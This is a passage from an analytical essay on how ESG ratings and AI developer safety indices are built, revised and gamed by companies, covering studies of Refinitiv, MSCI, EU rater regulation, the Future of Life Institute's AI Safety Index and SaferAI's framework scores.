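The investigation lists reasons that MSCI cited at least once for upgrades but does not show how much each contributed, and it did not analyse downgrades in the same way. It also counted only cuts in total emissions, so it left out companies that reduced only their emissions intensity. Bloomberg disclosed that its parent company sells ESG ratings and so competes with MSCI. But the investigation's main finding fits the statistical evidence that ratings follow policies and targets much more closely than results.

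MSCI has a more favourable explanation for why upgrades outnumbered downgrades in these years. In a note about the year to February 2023, it said that companies in every sector had become better at managing environmental and social risks and were disclosing more. It also acknowledged that many investment funds had become highly rated, including funds that track a broad market index. This was partly because MSCI gave funds extra credit for holding companies whose ratings were rising. An index fund holds roughly the average company, so investors learn very little from its high rating.

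### Scores that change after the fact

Testing a rating against later events requires knowing what the rating was at the time. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, found that Refinitiv's database did not preserve its original scores. They downloaded the scores for 2011 to 2017 in September 2018 and again in September 2020, after the change in method. In the second download, the median score was 18% lower overall and 44% lower for environmental performance. Only 70% of the companies in the top tenth were the same in both downloads.

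The changes also affected whether ratings seemed to predict share returns. Companies' environmental and social scores had no link with their later returns in the original data, but in the rewritten data a score one standard deviation higher went with returns 0.94 percentage points higher per year. An investor who tested a strategy on the rewritten data would have seen a profit that nobody could have made using the scores available at the time.

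Refinitiv went on changing old scores. The researchers downloaded the data again on 9 February and 23 March 2021 and found that 86% of the historical scores had changed between the two dates, mostly by small amounts. The underlying data had changed for only 6% of companies. Refinitiv had told customers in 2020 that scores more than three years old would be final.

In Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?*, a Refinitiv spokesperson said it was "patently false" that the company had made changes in secret. Refinitiv had announced its new method in a press release on 15 April 2020, after discussing it with customers since 2019. The researchers also describe the 2020 change as announced. Their complaint about unannounced changes is about later ones, which the spokesperson's reply does not address.

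Berg, Fabisik and Sautner suspect a commercial motive. Investors pay for ESG ratings and prefer ones that predict returns, so a rater benefits if its past scores appear to have done so. This is possible, but there are more innocent explanations for both findings. Refinitiv's scores are percentile ranks, which depend on the other companies in the database. In simplified form:

score = 100 × (number of companies that did worse + ½) ÷ total number of companies

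A company that beats five others in a group of ten scores 55. If Refinitiv adds ten weaker companies to the group, the score rises to 77.5, even though the company's own data have not changed. Additions and corrections could therefore alter many scores at once. The new method also favoured companies that disclosed more, and those companies may have happened to earn high returns in the 2010s. The researchers showed that the historical scores changed in a flattering direction, but not that anyone intended this.

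In January 2021, Refinitiv began selling access to the scores as they stood on each date. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner think this may have been a response to an earlier draft of their paper. The archive solves the problem for customers who pay extra.

MSCI has been accused of the opposite, keeping ratings the same when they should change. MIT Sloan's *Study suggests MSCI's ESG ratings favor stability over frequent updates* (2026) describes a working paper by Florian Berg, Jess Cornaggia and two colleagues. They tried to reconstruct the ratings that MSCI's published rules would have given about 16,000 companies a year from 2014 to 2022, then compared them with the actual ratings. MSCI's actual scores clustered just short of the boundaries between letter grades. The reconstructed scores did not, so the researchers concluded that MSCI's review committees had caused the clustering. Fewer grade changes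 save investors money because they have to trade less.

MSCI (2026) rejected the findings. It said that the researchers could not reproduce its scores accurately and had overlooked a 2020 update to its method. It also denied the paper's claim that committees move ratings towards those of competitors, saying that its analysts have no access to competitors' scores. In April 2026 MSCI published a chart of its ratings that shows no clustering at the boundaries. The chart is weak evidence about the period up to 2022, and MSCI came close to admitting that there had been such patterns when it said it had addressed historical ones "where" they occurred.

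Both sides also cite nearly the same figure. MIT Sloan presents it as striking that only 24.3% of the cases in the study led to a new grade, while MSCI argues that it cannot be suppressing changes because at least 25% of its ratings change every year. Interpreting either figure requires knowing how many ratings should have changed.

The paper's estimate of the cost to investors is also open to question. Shares fell by an average of 2.8% in the year after a downgrade, but did not fall when a committee had apparently blocked one. The researchers infer that investors missed a warning. But if funds sell shares because of the downgrade itself, as the earlier study by Berg, Heeb and Kölbel suggests, shares would not fall without one, and investors might not have missed any warning. MSCI says clients can see its scores from before the committees' adjustments. Publishing those scores for 2014 to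 2022 would settle most of the argument.

### Who pays the rater

Investors pay for most ESG ratings, but companies pay for their own credit ratings, which gives credit rating agencies a reason to please the companies they rate. Moody's and S&P brought this conflict of interest into ESG ratings in 2019, when Moody's bought Vigeo Eiris and S&P bought RobecoSAM's rating business.

In *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?*, Li, Lou and Zhang (2024) compared how the two ESG raters' scores changed after the purchases for companies that already paid the new owners for credit ratings and for companies that did not. They used ratings from Refinitiv, MSCI and Sustainalytics as a benchmark for any real change in conduct. Across more than 25,000 ratings, the credit clients' ESG ratings rose by 17% of a standard deviation more than the other companies' ratings. If scores follow a bell curve, that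 would move a company from the middle of the ranking to about the 57th percentile.

Favouritism is the most likely explanation for the clients' higher ESG scores, though the study did not identify who changed the scores or how. Credit analysts see private information about their clients, and some of it might justify a higher score. But Li and colleagues found that the ratings became worse at predicting ESG news, when better information should have improved them. The increase was also larger for companies that gave the owners more business, and smaller for those with more transparent disclosures, where outsiders could more easily notice a generous rating. The clients sold more green bonds, which raise money for environmental projects, and the agencies kept more of their credit rating business.

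A rater's owners can influence its ratings too. Tang, Yan and Yao found in *The Determinants of ESG Ratings* that companies sharing a major shareholder with a rater got higher ratings from that rater but not from others, and that those with inflated ratings went on to perform worse. Some raters also sell advice. Cornaggia and Cornaggia point out that ISS produces ESG ratings while its corporate services business offers to help companies improve their ratings.

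### The new rules

ESG raters operated for decades without rules of their own. Since 2 July 2026, the European Union's Regulation 2024/3005 has required firms to get authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to sell ESG ratings in the EU. Raters based elsewhere can instead qualify if the EU accepts their home country's rules as equivalent, if an authorised European affiliate endorses their ratings, or, for smaller firms, if ESMA recognises them. Small raters can choose a lighter regime for up to three years. A bank that rates companies only for its own use doesn't need authorisation.

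The law deals with several of the problems that researchers have found, but it does not tell raters what to conclude.

| Problem | What the EU law requires |
|---|---|
| Readers mistake financial risk for effect on the world | Raters must state whether a rating covers risks to the company, its effects on the world, or both |
| One overall score hides its parts | Raters must give separate environmental, social and governance scores, or disclose the weights if they combine them |
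| Outsiders cannot check the method | Raters must publish their methods, models and main assumptions |
| Raters sell other services to the same companies | The firm that issues ESG ratings may not also sell consulting, audits or credit ratings |
| Owners and other interests influence ratings | Raters must identify conflicts of interest, then remove them or manage and disclose them |

The ban on selling credit ratings applies to the legal entity, not the whole corporate group. The favouritism Li and colleagues found ran from parent to subsidiary, so the ban would not have prevented it. Preventing such favouritism therefore depends largely on how strictly ESMA enforces the general duty to manage conflicts. The law gave existing raters until early November 2026 to apply for authorisation, so it is too soon to know whether the law has improved ratings.

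The United Kingdom has chosen a similar system that starts later, and raters will need authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority from June 2028. India acted first, in 2023, when its securities regulator added ESG raters to its regulations for credit rating agencies and required them to register. The regulator also made each rater choose between charging investors and charging the companies it rates.

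### The dispute over remedies

Kumar and colleagues, writing for the London School of Economics, argue that regulators were wrong to model their rules for ESG raters on those for credit raters. Governments license credit raters because banks' capital requirements depend on credit ratings, and because mistaken AAA ratings helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. A bad ESG rating may lead to a poor investment, but it doesn't spread losses through the financial system.

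Kumar and colleagues also argue that licensing can do harm. They report that strict rules in India led several established global raters to leave rather than compromise their independence. Domestic raters with shorter records took their place, and investors had fewer perspectives to choose from. Kumar and colleagues do not name the raters that left or say how much business they had in India, so it is hard to tell whether they left mainly because of the rules or because the market was too small to justify the cost of complying. The example is a reasonable warning about strict licensing, but it is weak evidence about what the EU's rules will do.

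Kumar and colleagues would instead spend the money on better company disclosures and on checking them. Existing securities law and voluntary codes could handle raters' conflicts of interest and require raters to explain their methods. Berg, Jay and colleagues also favour standardising disclosure, and propose that raters use the same categories so that customers can compare raters. They estimate that Trucost, a widely used data provider, fills in about 80% of its figures for companies' direct emissions and purchased energy because companies have not supplied them.

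They oppose a standard rating partly because companies would exploit it. In a weighted sum, a better score on one topic can offset a worse score on another. With a single official formula, a company that added one woman to its board could calculate how much more carbon it could emit without lowering its total score.

Others want closer supervision of the raters. Li and colleagues think regulators are right to worry about commercial ties and should write rules to limit them. Dustyn Lanz of the consultancy ESG Global Advisors told Wealth Professional that changing old scores without disclosure would be "indefensible". He also said the Refinitiv study pointed to a need for a code of conduct or a regulator.

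The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The EU law licenses raters, as the critics fear, but it also forbids ESMA from interfering with their methods or the content of their ratings, so raters can still disagree with each other. Kumar and colleagues accept that raters should disclose their methods and manage conflicts of interest. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether anyone should need permission to issue a rating and whether voluntary codes are enough.

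The evidence favours binding rules for raters. Better disclosure by the rated companies would not have stopped Refinitiv from rewriting old scores or Moody's and S&P from favouring their clients, because those problems arose inside the raters. Researchers, rather than customers, discovered the problems with the help of old downloads they happened to have kept. Even without licensing raters, regulators could require each one to keep a public archive of its original scores and to show where a committee had overruled its method.

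Neither camp's remedy would make ratings depend more on results. A licensed rater can publish its method and have no conflicts of interest, and still give firms more credit for setting targets than for achieving results.

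## Why scoring practices can miss a firm's net effect

Honest raters with better data would record companies' promises and procedures more accurately, but that record could still be a poor guide to a company's net effect on the world. Part of the problem is how companies behave once investors watch their scores. The rest is arithmetic and would remain even if no company responded to its rating.

### Effort moves to what the score covers

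Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why employers so often pay fixed wages when they could pay for results. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared teachers would neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, this can happen.

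In the model, a worker divides time among several tasks. An hour is equally tiring whichever task it goes to, and the worker will put in a certain number of hours willingly, without a bonus. If the employer then offers a bonus for one task only:

worker's gain = bonus × hours on the rewarded task − cost of all hours worked

An hour on any other task adds to the cost and earns nothing, so the worker stops doing those tasks.

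Suppose a chemical plant has a safety officer who will work 45 hours a week and divide the time however the manager asks. The officer can write safety procedures, which a rater can read, or inspect equipment, which a rater cannot see. In this invented example:

injuries prevented = 2 × √(hours writing) + 4 × √(hours inspecting)

Because of the square roots, the first hours on each task prevent the most injuries. The best way to divide 45 hours is 9 for writing and 36 for inspecting, which prevents (2 × 3) + (4 × 6) = 30 injuries. Now suppose the plant wants a better rating and offers the officer a bonus for writing. The officer works 49 hours and spends all of them on procedures. The plant's score goes up, but this prevents only 2 × 7 = 14 injuries, so there are 16 more injuries than before.

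Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result, that the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus when a job is worthless unless the worker does the unmeasured task. This holds even if the employer can measure the other task well. They use this to explain why homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing on time. A homeowner can easily check the date, but not how much care the builder took.

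The model fits companies less well than it fits the safety officer. A company has reasons besides ratings to inspect its equipment, such as lawsuits and the cost of a shutdown. Doing one task may also make the other easier. If a written procedure makes a pump quicker to inspect, rewarding the writing can lead to more inspection, which strengthens the case for the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the tasks to different people, so that one writes for a bonus and the other inspects for a fixed wage. This protects the inspector's hours, but the company can still cut the inspector's budget to pay for more writing.

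Companies have mostly responded to poor scores by improving their reporting, which is broadly consistent with the model.

### Policies that stay on paper

In the model, the scored task takes real effort, but many policies take hardly any. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt the formal structures, such as policies, that others expect of them in order to look legitimate, and keep those structures separate from daily work when the two conflict. Sociologists call this decoupling. A mining company may need an anti-corruption policy to satisfy investors, and also need local managers who can get permits quickly. It can have both, without anyone at head office intending to deceive, if head office publishes the policy and never asks how the managers got the permits so quickly.

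A company can also carry out a policy without achieving its purpose. Berg and colleagues imagine a regulator who judges discrimination by the share of managers from historically disadvantaged groups. A company could reach the target share and keep mistreating those employees.

Investors may reward a policy before it has achieved anything. Bams and van der Kroft found that investors who had signed the United Nations' Principles for Responsible Investment increased their holdings in a company by 4.54% when its aspirations rose by one standard deviation. They did not respond to changes in its performance. A company that wants their money therefore gains from announcing a policy, but not from spending more to make it work.

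The gap between a firm's promises and its results may be temporary, although the evidence that results follow is weak. A written policy can become useful later, for example if a worker cites it when a supervisor objects to stopping a dangerous job.

### When one topic pays for another

Weighted sums also let a gain on one topic hide a loss on another. Berg and colleagues give the example of a company that scores 60 for its treatment of women and 20 for its treatment of LGBTQ+ employees, an average of 40. To raise the lower score, the company asks the rater whether it may discriminate a little less against LGBTQ+ employees and a little more against women. The scores might become 50 for women and 30 for LGBTQ+ employees, for example. The average would still be 40, so a rater who looked only at the average would have no reason to refuse. Most people would nevertheless find the request outrageous,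 because treating one group decently does not give a company the right to mistreat another.

The same arithmetic sets a price for each topic in terms of every other. In Berg and colleagues' example of a woman joining the board, the company can emit this much more carbon at the same overall score:

extra tonnes = (weight of board score × points gained) ÷ (weight of carbon score × points lost per tonne)

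Suppose the two topics have equal weights, the new director adds 5 points to the board score, and every 1,000 tonnes of carbon takes 1 point off the carbon score. The appointment then cancels out the effect of 5,000 tonnes of carbon on the overall rating. These figures are invented, but the same calculation can be done for real ratings because weighted sums reproduce them closely.

A company can neglect a topic without lowering its score if the rater gives that topic no weight. Berg and colleagues give the example of child labour in an industry where it has no material effect on profits. If a rater leaves it out for that reason, a company can employ more children and its rating won't fall.

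Berg and colleagues think a non-linear formula would better reflect people's objections to such trades. Two familiar ones, taking the geometric mean and using only the lowest score, solve only part of the problem. The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product, so it falls to zero if either score does.

| Score for women | Score for LGBTQ+ employees | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
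|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 40 | 34.6 | 20 |
| 50 | 30 | 40 | 38.7 | 30 |
| 80 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Both alternatives stop a company from making up for terrible treatment of one group with excellent treatment of another. But the company in the example would still raise its total by treating women worse and LGBTQ+ employees better. To discourage that, a rater would have to penalise any decline in a score, whatever happened to the others.

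Some trades are acceptable. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that some people would tolerate a slightly worse human rights record in return for an enormous cut in emissions. They show that the formulas permit these trades, but not that companies plan them. Readers can avoid being misled by checking the separate scores, both in ESG ratings and in an AI safety index that averages its grades.

### What would have happened otherwise

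Even a perfect record of a company's own conduct leaves out what other people do because of that conduct. This is a problem of additionality, meaning whether an action changes the total outcome or only who gets the credit.

Berg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary town in Oregon that gets all its electricity from a one-megawatt hydroelectric plant running at full capacity. Amazon builds a data centre nearby that also needs one megawatt, and outbids the town for the plant's entire output. The town now has to buy electricity from the grid, where the extra power comes from coal.

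A coal plant emits very roughly one tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so generating one megawatt from coal for a year (8,760 hours) emits about 8,800 tonnes.

| | Before the contract | Yearly emissions | After the contract | Yearly emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 1 megawatt of hydro | 0 | 1 megawatt of coal | 8,800 tonnes |
| Data centre | Not built | 0 | 1 megawatt of hydro | 0 |
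| Total | | 0 | | 8,800 tonnes |

Amazon reports zero emissions for the data centre, and the town seems to have become a polluter though it uses no more electricity than before. Berg and colleagues would assign the coal to Amazon because the total rose when Amazon arrived.

That answer depends on what would have happened otherwise. If Amazon would otherwise have built the same data centre next to a coal-powered town, choosing Oregon made no difference to emissions. If the higher price persuades the plant's owner to build a second dam, the town may soon have clean power again. An auditor can check that Amazon bought hydroelectricity, but not where it would have built instead. Berg and colleagues call accounting for additionality one of the most difficult tasks in measurement.

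Companies can make a similar switch by selling factories. *Does ESG divestment cut emissions?* (Powell, 2026) describes a study by Duchin, Gao and Xu of 888 sales involving 1,105 American plants between 2000 and 2020. Toxic releases at the sold plants did not fall compared with those at similar plants that stayed with their owners, and the study was precise enough to detect fairly small changes. Yet the sellers' environmental ratings rose by 160% of the sample average, and their chance of facing enforcement by the Environmental Protection Agency fell by about five percentage points. The buyers tended to be under less scrutiny and often already did business with the seller.

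*A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment* (Oehmke and Opp, 2025) proposes a "social profitability index" for investors with limited money. The index accounts for how much harm an investment prevents compared with what the company would do without that investor. Paying for filters that a factory was about to install anyway would therefore count as preventing no harm, even if the filters made the factory much cleaner.

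### Writing out the net effect

For a harm such as carbon emissions, a company's net effect has three parts:

net effect = its own harm − harm it displaces + change in harm through its effect on others' conduct

A positive result means the company increases total harm. Displaced harm is what competitors would have caused by serving the same customers. The last term covers everything else that people do differently because of the company, such as copying its technology, obeying a law it lobbied for, or switching to coal because it bought the hydroelectricity. The Oregon data centre has no emissions of its own and displaces none, so its net effect is 0 − 0 + 8,800 tonnes.

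Suppose a cement company emits 700,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to make a million tonnes of cement. Its competitors emit 0.85 tonnes for each tonne of cement, and they avoid emitting 50,000 tonnes a year by copying the company's kilns. The company's net effect on emissions depends on how much of its cement the competitors would make if the company did not exist.

| Cement that competitors would make instead | Own emissions | Displaced emissions | Effect on others | Net effect |
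|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 tonnes | 700,000 | 765,000 | −50,000 | −115,000 |
| 400,000 tonnes | 700,000 | 340,000 | −50,000 | +310,000 |

The company lowers total emissions in one case and raises them in the other. Its policies, kilns and measured emissions are the same in both, so it would get the same rating.

A practice score is based on policies, procedures and targets, which are only indirect evidence of the company's own harm. Raters who also include measured results assess that harm better. The score leaves out displaced harm and includes only limited evidence of the company's effect on others, such as its rules for suppliers or its policy on lobbying.

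Raters have some excuse for leaving out displaced harm, because almost any polluter can argue that a worse competitor would take its place, and a rater could not reliably check. Net effect is also a poor way to assign blame, though it is useful for predicting what would change if one company disappeared. Suppose two identical companies share a market, and either would take over all the other's customers if it closed. Each displaces as much harm as it causes, so each has a net effect of zero, although together they produce all the pollution.

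### Why rewarding the cleanest companies may not cut emissions

Many investors use scores to move money from dirty companies to clean ones. Whether this helps depends on how each kind of company responds to a change in its cost of capital, the return that its lenders and shareholders demand. Hartzmark and Shue (2024), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, argue that clean companies barely respond and that dirty ones get worse.

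Hartzmark and Shue compare two American companies. Travelers, an insurer, emitted 33,477 tonnes of carbon in 2021, while Martin Marietta, which supplies building materials, emitted about 5.1 million. If Travelers eliminated its emissions, the reduction would equal a 0.7% cut by Martin Marietta. Martin Marietta also has more room to increase its emissions. It cut them from 0.84 tonnes per tonne of cement in 2016 to 0.77 in 2019, and Hartzmark and Shue estimate that undoing its recent efficiency gains would add about a million tonnes a year.

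They expect dirty companies to get worse because cleaner equipment is expensive at first and pays off slowly. The value of a project whose income grows at a steady rate is:

value = next year's income ÷ (cost of capital − growth rate)

Suppose a cement maker can keep an old kiln that earns $10 million every year, or choose a cleaner project that earns $6 million next year and 4% more each year after that. With a 10% cost of capital, both are worth $100 million. At 11%, the old kiln is worth $90.9 million and the cleaner project $85.7 million, so the company keeps the dirtier kiln.

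Hartzmark and Shue tested this on listed American companies from 2002 to 2020. They measured each company's emissions intensity, which is its emissions, both direct and from purchased energy, divided by its revenue. The dirtiest fifth, which they call brown, had 261 times the emissions intensity of the cleanest fifth, which they call green.

| What happened to a brown company | Change in emissions per million dollars of revenue |
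|---|---|
| Its cost of capital rose by one percentage point | 6.2 tonnes more |
| Its shares returned 10% in the previous year | About 8 tonnes less |
| It fell into financial distress | Roughly 40 to 75 tonnes more |

Green companies emitted only about 5 tonnes per million dollars in total, and their responses were small and inconsistent.

A new chief executive might both reduce emissions and impress investors, which would create a link even if the cost of capital had no effect. To address this, the researchers also used the share returns of other companies in the same industry. Another test used changes in investors' demand for dividends, which affect the share prices of companies that pay them for reasons unrelated to pollution. The results were in the same direction. The effects of share returns were larger after five years than after one, so they probably do not come from short-term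 disruptions, such as an airline flying half-empty planes until it can cut its routes.

The effect is smaller than the comparison with green companies suggests. Brown companies emitted an average of 1,308 tonnes per million dollars of revenue, so an extra 6.2 tonnes is a rise of just under 0.5%. If more expensive capital also reduced a brown company's output by more than that, its total emissions would fall. Hartzmark and Shue acknowledge that a large enough increase in the cost of capital would shrink brown companies and their total emissions, and they do not claim to have shown that the strategy raises emissions overall.

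The July 2026 version (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) makes the same central argument. According to Powell, it also estimates how total emissions change when a hypothetical brown company has to pay one percentage point more for capital than a green one, each with $35 billion in sales. The result depends on whether customers can switch. If the money moves between industries, total emissions rise by 83,720 tonnes, because customers can't replace cement with insurance and cement output barely falls. If it moves between companies in the same industry, customers switch to the cleaner one and emissions fall by 18,326 tonnes. Both changes are tiny compared with the brown company's emissions of about 46 million tonnes, and a different assumption about customers could turn the increase into a decrease.

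### Objections to Hartzmark and Shue

Berk and van Binsbergen (2021), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculated that divestment changes the cost of capital too little to influence companies' investment decisions. Powell reports the published version's figure as 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. For a change that small, Hartzmark and Shue's estimate implies only about 0.03 extra tonnes per million dollars of revenue. Gormsen (2025), in *Climate Capitalists*, studied what managers believe they pay for capital and found a difference of two percentage points between green and brown companies in 2023, more than 400 times as much. Managers may overestimate the difference, but their beliefs still affect what they build.

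Hartzmark and Shue's model also assumes that a brown company's cost of capital rises equally for all its projects. *Asset returns as carbon taxes* (Chittaro, Piazzesi and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that managers of utilities perceive a lower cost of capital for their cleaner divisions. In the cement example, the company would choose the cleaner project if that project's cost of capital stayed at 10% while the old kiln's rose to 11%. So if investors distinguish between projects, a higher cost of capital for brown companies need not make them dirtier.

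Investors could also reward brown companies for improving. Hartzmark and Shue found that sustainable funds and MSCI's environmental ratings responded to the percentage by which a company cut its emissions rather than the number of tonnes. A green company that goes from 5 tonnes per million dollars to 2.5 has cut its emissions by 50%, while a brown one that goes from 1,308 to 1,177 has cut them by only 10%, but that is 52 times as many tonnes per million dollars. The funds increased their holdings of green companies that made a given percentage cut, but not of brown companies that made the same percentage cut.

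Bams and van der Kroft give a more hopeful account. They found that when responsible investors' stake in a company in transition was one standard deviation larger, the company's cost of equity was later about 0.27 percentage points lower. They found no such effect for companies that were already sustainable, or on borrowing costs. But their "in transition" group includes most companies, and these investors responded to companies' aspirations, so some of the cheaper capital probably went to companies that had only made promises.

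Evidence on investment partly supports Hartzmark and Shue's mechanism. *Grow and Pollute but Invest and Clean* (2026) reports that higher investment in American factories was followed by slower growth in toxic releases in four industries, including machinery and wood products. In printing, it was followed by faster growth, perhaps because printers were expanding. Cheaper capital can pay for cleaner production or for expansion.

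Chittaro and colleagues agree that punishing dirty companies is the wrong approach, but for a different reason. In their model, demanding higher returns from dirtier companies can have the same effect as a carbon tax if every investor does it. If investors with 2% of the wealth are indifferent to pollution, they end up owning the dirtiest companies, and emissions fall by only half as much as they would under a $100 carbon tax. By contrast, investors with 2% of the wealth can achieve about a quarter of that cut by subsidising electricity companies, including some dirtier ones, because power companies can replace coal fairly easily.

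A rating that compares companies within an industry has an advantage over a simple ranking by emissions because it can direct money to the cleaner of two cement makers. But the industries have to be narrow. Hartzmark and Shue note that MSCI's sustainable indexes balance their holdings across 11 broad sectors, one of which contains both farms and pharmacies. An index can therefore move money from farms to pharmacies without changing that sector's overall share. Sustainable funds as a whole held livestock producers at 7% of their market weight and insurers at 232%.

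## What AI developer indices measure and whether they agree

Three groups publish detailed scores for the companies that build the most capable AI models. The Future of Life Institute grades the companies' overall safety practices. SaferAI, a risk management non-profit, scores their written safety frameworks, and a team from Stanford and other universities scores how much the companies disclose. These scores can be tested in the same way as ESG ratings, by checking what kinds of indicators they use and whether different scorers rank companies in the same order.

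### How the AI Safety Index grades a company

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from developers' publications, news reports and outside tests, and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. A panel of seven researchers and governance experts read the evidence and gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. They graded against an absolute standard, so a company could not earn a good grade merely by being better than its competitors, as it can in MSCI's ratings.

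The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them twice:

domain score = average of the reviewers' grades in that domain

overall score = average of the six domain scores

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
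| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D−) | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

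The institute appears to round scores down to the nearest letter grade. A D− is worth 0.7, so xAI's score of 0.65 counts as an F, and two companies with an F in the same domain may have quite different scores.

Within a domain, each reviewer decides how much each indicator matters. This makes the index harder to game than a fixed formula, because a company cannot calculate how many points a new policy will earn. Reviewers can also discount a policy they think is hollow. For example, they marked Meta down on whistleblowing, despite its reasonable written policy, because the company had enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. However, outsiders cannot reproduce the grades or tell which evidence decided them.

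The final step does use fixed weights, since each domain counts for a sixth of the total. Suppose xAI raised its Information Sharing grade from a D (1.0) to Anthropic's B+ (3.3) and changed nothing else. Its overall score would rise by:

(3.3 − 1.0) ÷ 6 = 0.38

That would raise xAI's score from 0.65 to 1.03, which is a D, and move it from seventh place to fifth. The indicators in this domain include publishing the standing instructions given to a model, signing the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, and answering the institute's own survey. A company could do all three without testing its models any more carefully. Raising Existential Safety from an F to a D+, the best grade any company received, would add only about 0.22 but would probably take years of research.

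Given how the grade is calculated, xAI could raise it more easily by publishing more documents than by improving its research. Reviewers might not give a B+ for documents alone, since the domain also covers how a company lobbies on safety laws. Publication can also make a company safer, because outsiders can then find its mistakes.

### What the 37 indicators record

The table sorts the indicators into the types used earlier for ESG ratings. The sorting is a judgement based on the institute's definitions of what each indicator assesses.

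| Type | Number | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 7 | Methods for drawing out dangerous capabilities; whistleblowing policy transparency; system prompts; behaviour specifications; reporting to the G7; answering the institute's survey; leaders' openness about extreme risks |
| Policy | 11 | Four on safety frameworks; existential safety strategy; company structure; whistleblowing policy quality; EU code of practice; Seoul safety commitments; statement on superintelligence; incident reporting commitments |
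| Protocol | 13 | Dangerous capability evaluations; human uplift trials; independent review; external testing; bug bounties; protection against fine-tuning; watermarking; user privacy; military use; internal monitoring; safety research; support for outside research; engagement with regulation |
| Target | 0 | None |
| Outcome | 4 | Four sets of safety benchmarks |
| Controversy | 2 | Major safety incidents; whistleblowing track record |

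By this count, 31 of the 37 indicators concern practices and six concern outcomes or controversies. Several could belong elsewhere:

- **Dangerous capability evaluations** produce measured results, such as how well a model answers questions about viruses. But the indicator assesses whether a company runs these tests, not whether its model turns out to be safe.
- **Protection against fine-tuning** concerns further training that can strip out a model's safeguards. The evidence is mostly about whether the company keeps its model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, private. It does not measure how much effort an attacker would need to remove the safeguards.
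- **Watermarking** and **user privacy** concern product features and default settings, such as whether a company trains on users' conversations unless they object. These are closer to procedures than to records of deception or leaked data.
- **Military use** and **engagement with regulation** concern conduct that fits none of the types well. Selling a model to an army is more than a procedure, but the sale alone does not reveal what harm followed.
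- **Safety benchmarks** measure how a model behaves under test conditions. They count as outcomes in the way that a car's official emissions figures do, which leaves open how the product behaves in use.

On a strict reading, only the two controversy indicators concern events in the world. On the most generous reading, 11 indicators do, counting everything in Current Harms, the whistleblowing record and the dangerous capability evaluations. The Future of Life Institute says Current Harms covers "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes", but its privacy and watermarking indicators do not fit that description.

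Information Sharing has ten indicators and Existential Safety has four, but each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, so the number of indicators is a poor guide to their influence. If reviewers weighted every indicator within a domain equally, the four benchmark indicators would determine about 7% of the overall score and the two controversy indicators another 6%. For comparison, measured performance determined roughly a sixth of a company's grade under MSCI's 2024 method. The reviewers' actual weights may be quite different, and their comments suggest that reported harms lowered the grades of some companies with good benchmark results.

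### Limits that the institute acknowledges

The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public information and acknowledges that this makes poor transparency hard to distinguish from poor safety. For instance, it could not assess how much companies spend protecting their models from theft, because they rarely publish this. It also could not verify individual claims and had to assume official reports were truthful, which it calls "a significant limitation given the high stakes involved."

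This matters more because the institute also concludes that companies' stated commitments are an unreliable guide to what they do, and eleven of its indicators are mainly about commitments. The panel can give less credit to companies with a poor record, but only where that record is public.

Missing information is a problem for reviewers as well as for formulas. Some reviewers found little to evaluate on whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there. ESG raters must also decide how to treat the gap when a company does not publish its injury rate. All four benchmark sets also lacked results for Meta's Muse Spark model, so reviewers had to judge Meta's current harms without evidence they had for the other eight companies.

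The institute also acknowledges that benchmarks probably understate harm, that safety culture is hard to observe, and that reviewers' backgrounds affect their judgement. The evidence on a company also sometimes covers several models. For xAI, the dangerous capability evaluations are for Grok 4.1, the privacy and fine-tuning evidence is for Grok 4.2, and the benchmark results are for Grok 4.3. A new model can behave differently from its predecessor, so xAI's grade describes the company's general record better than it describes any particular model.

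### Scoring the written frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is much narrower in scope. It scores the frameworks of the 12 companies that published one, as they had promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Most of the researchers worked at SaferAI.

The study scored each company's framework on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept. Scores range from 0%, if the framework does not mention the criterion, to 100%. A firm commitment scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". The study then combined the scores into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process.

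Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion:

peer ceiling = weighted average of the highest score that any company got on each criterion

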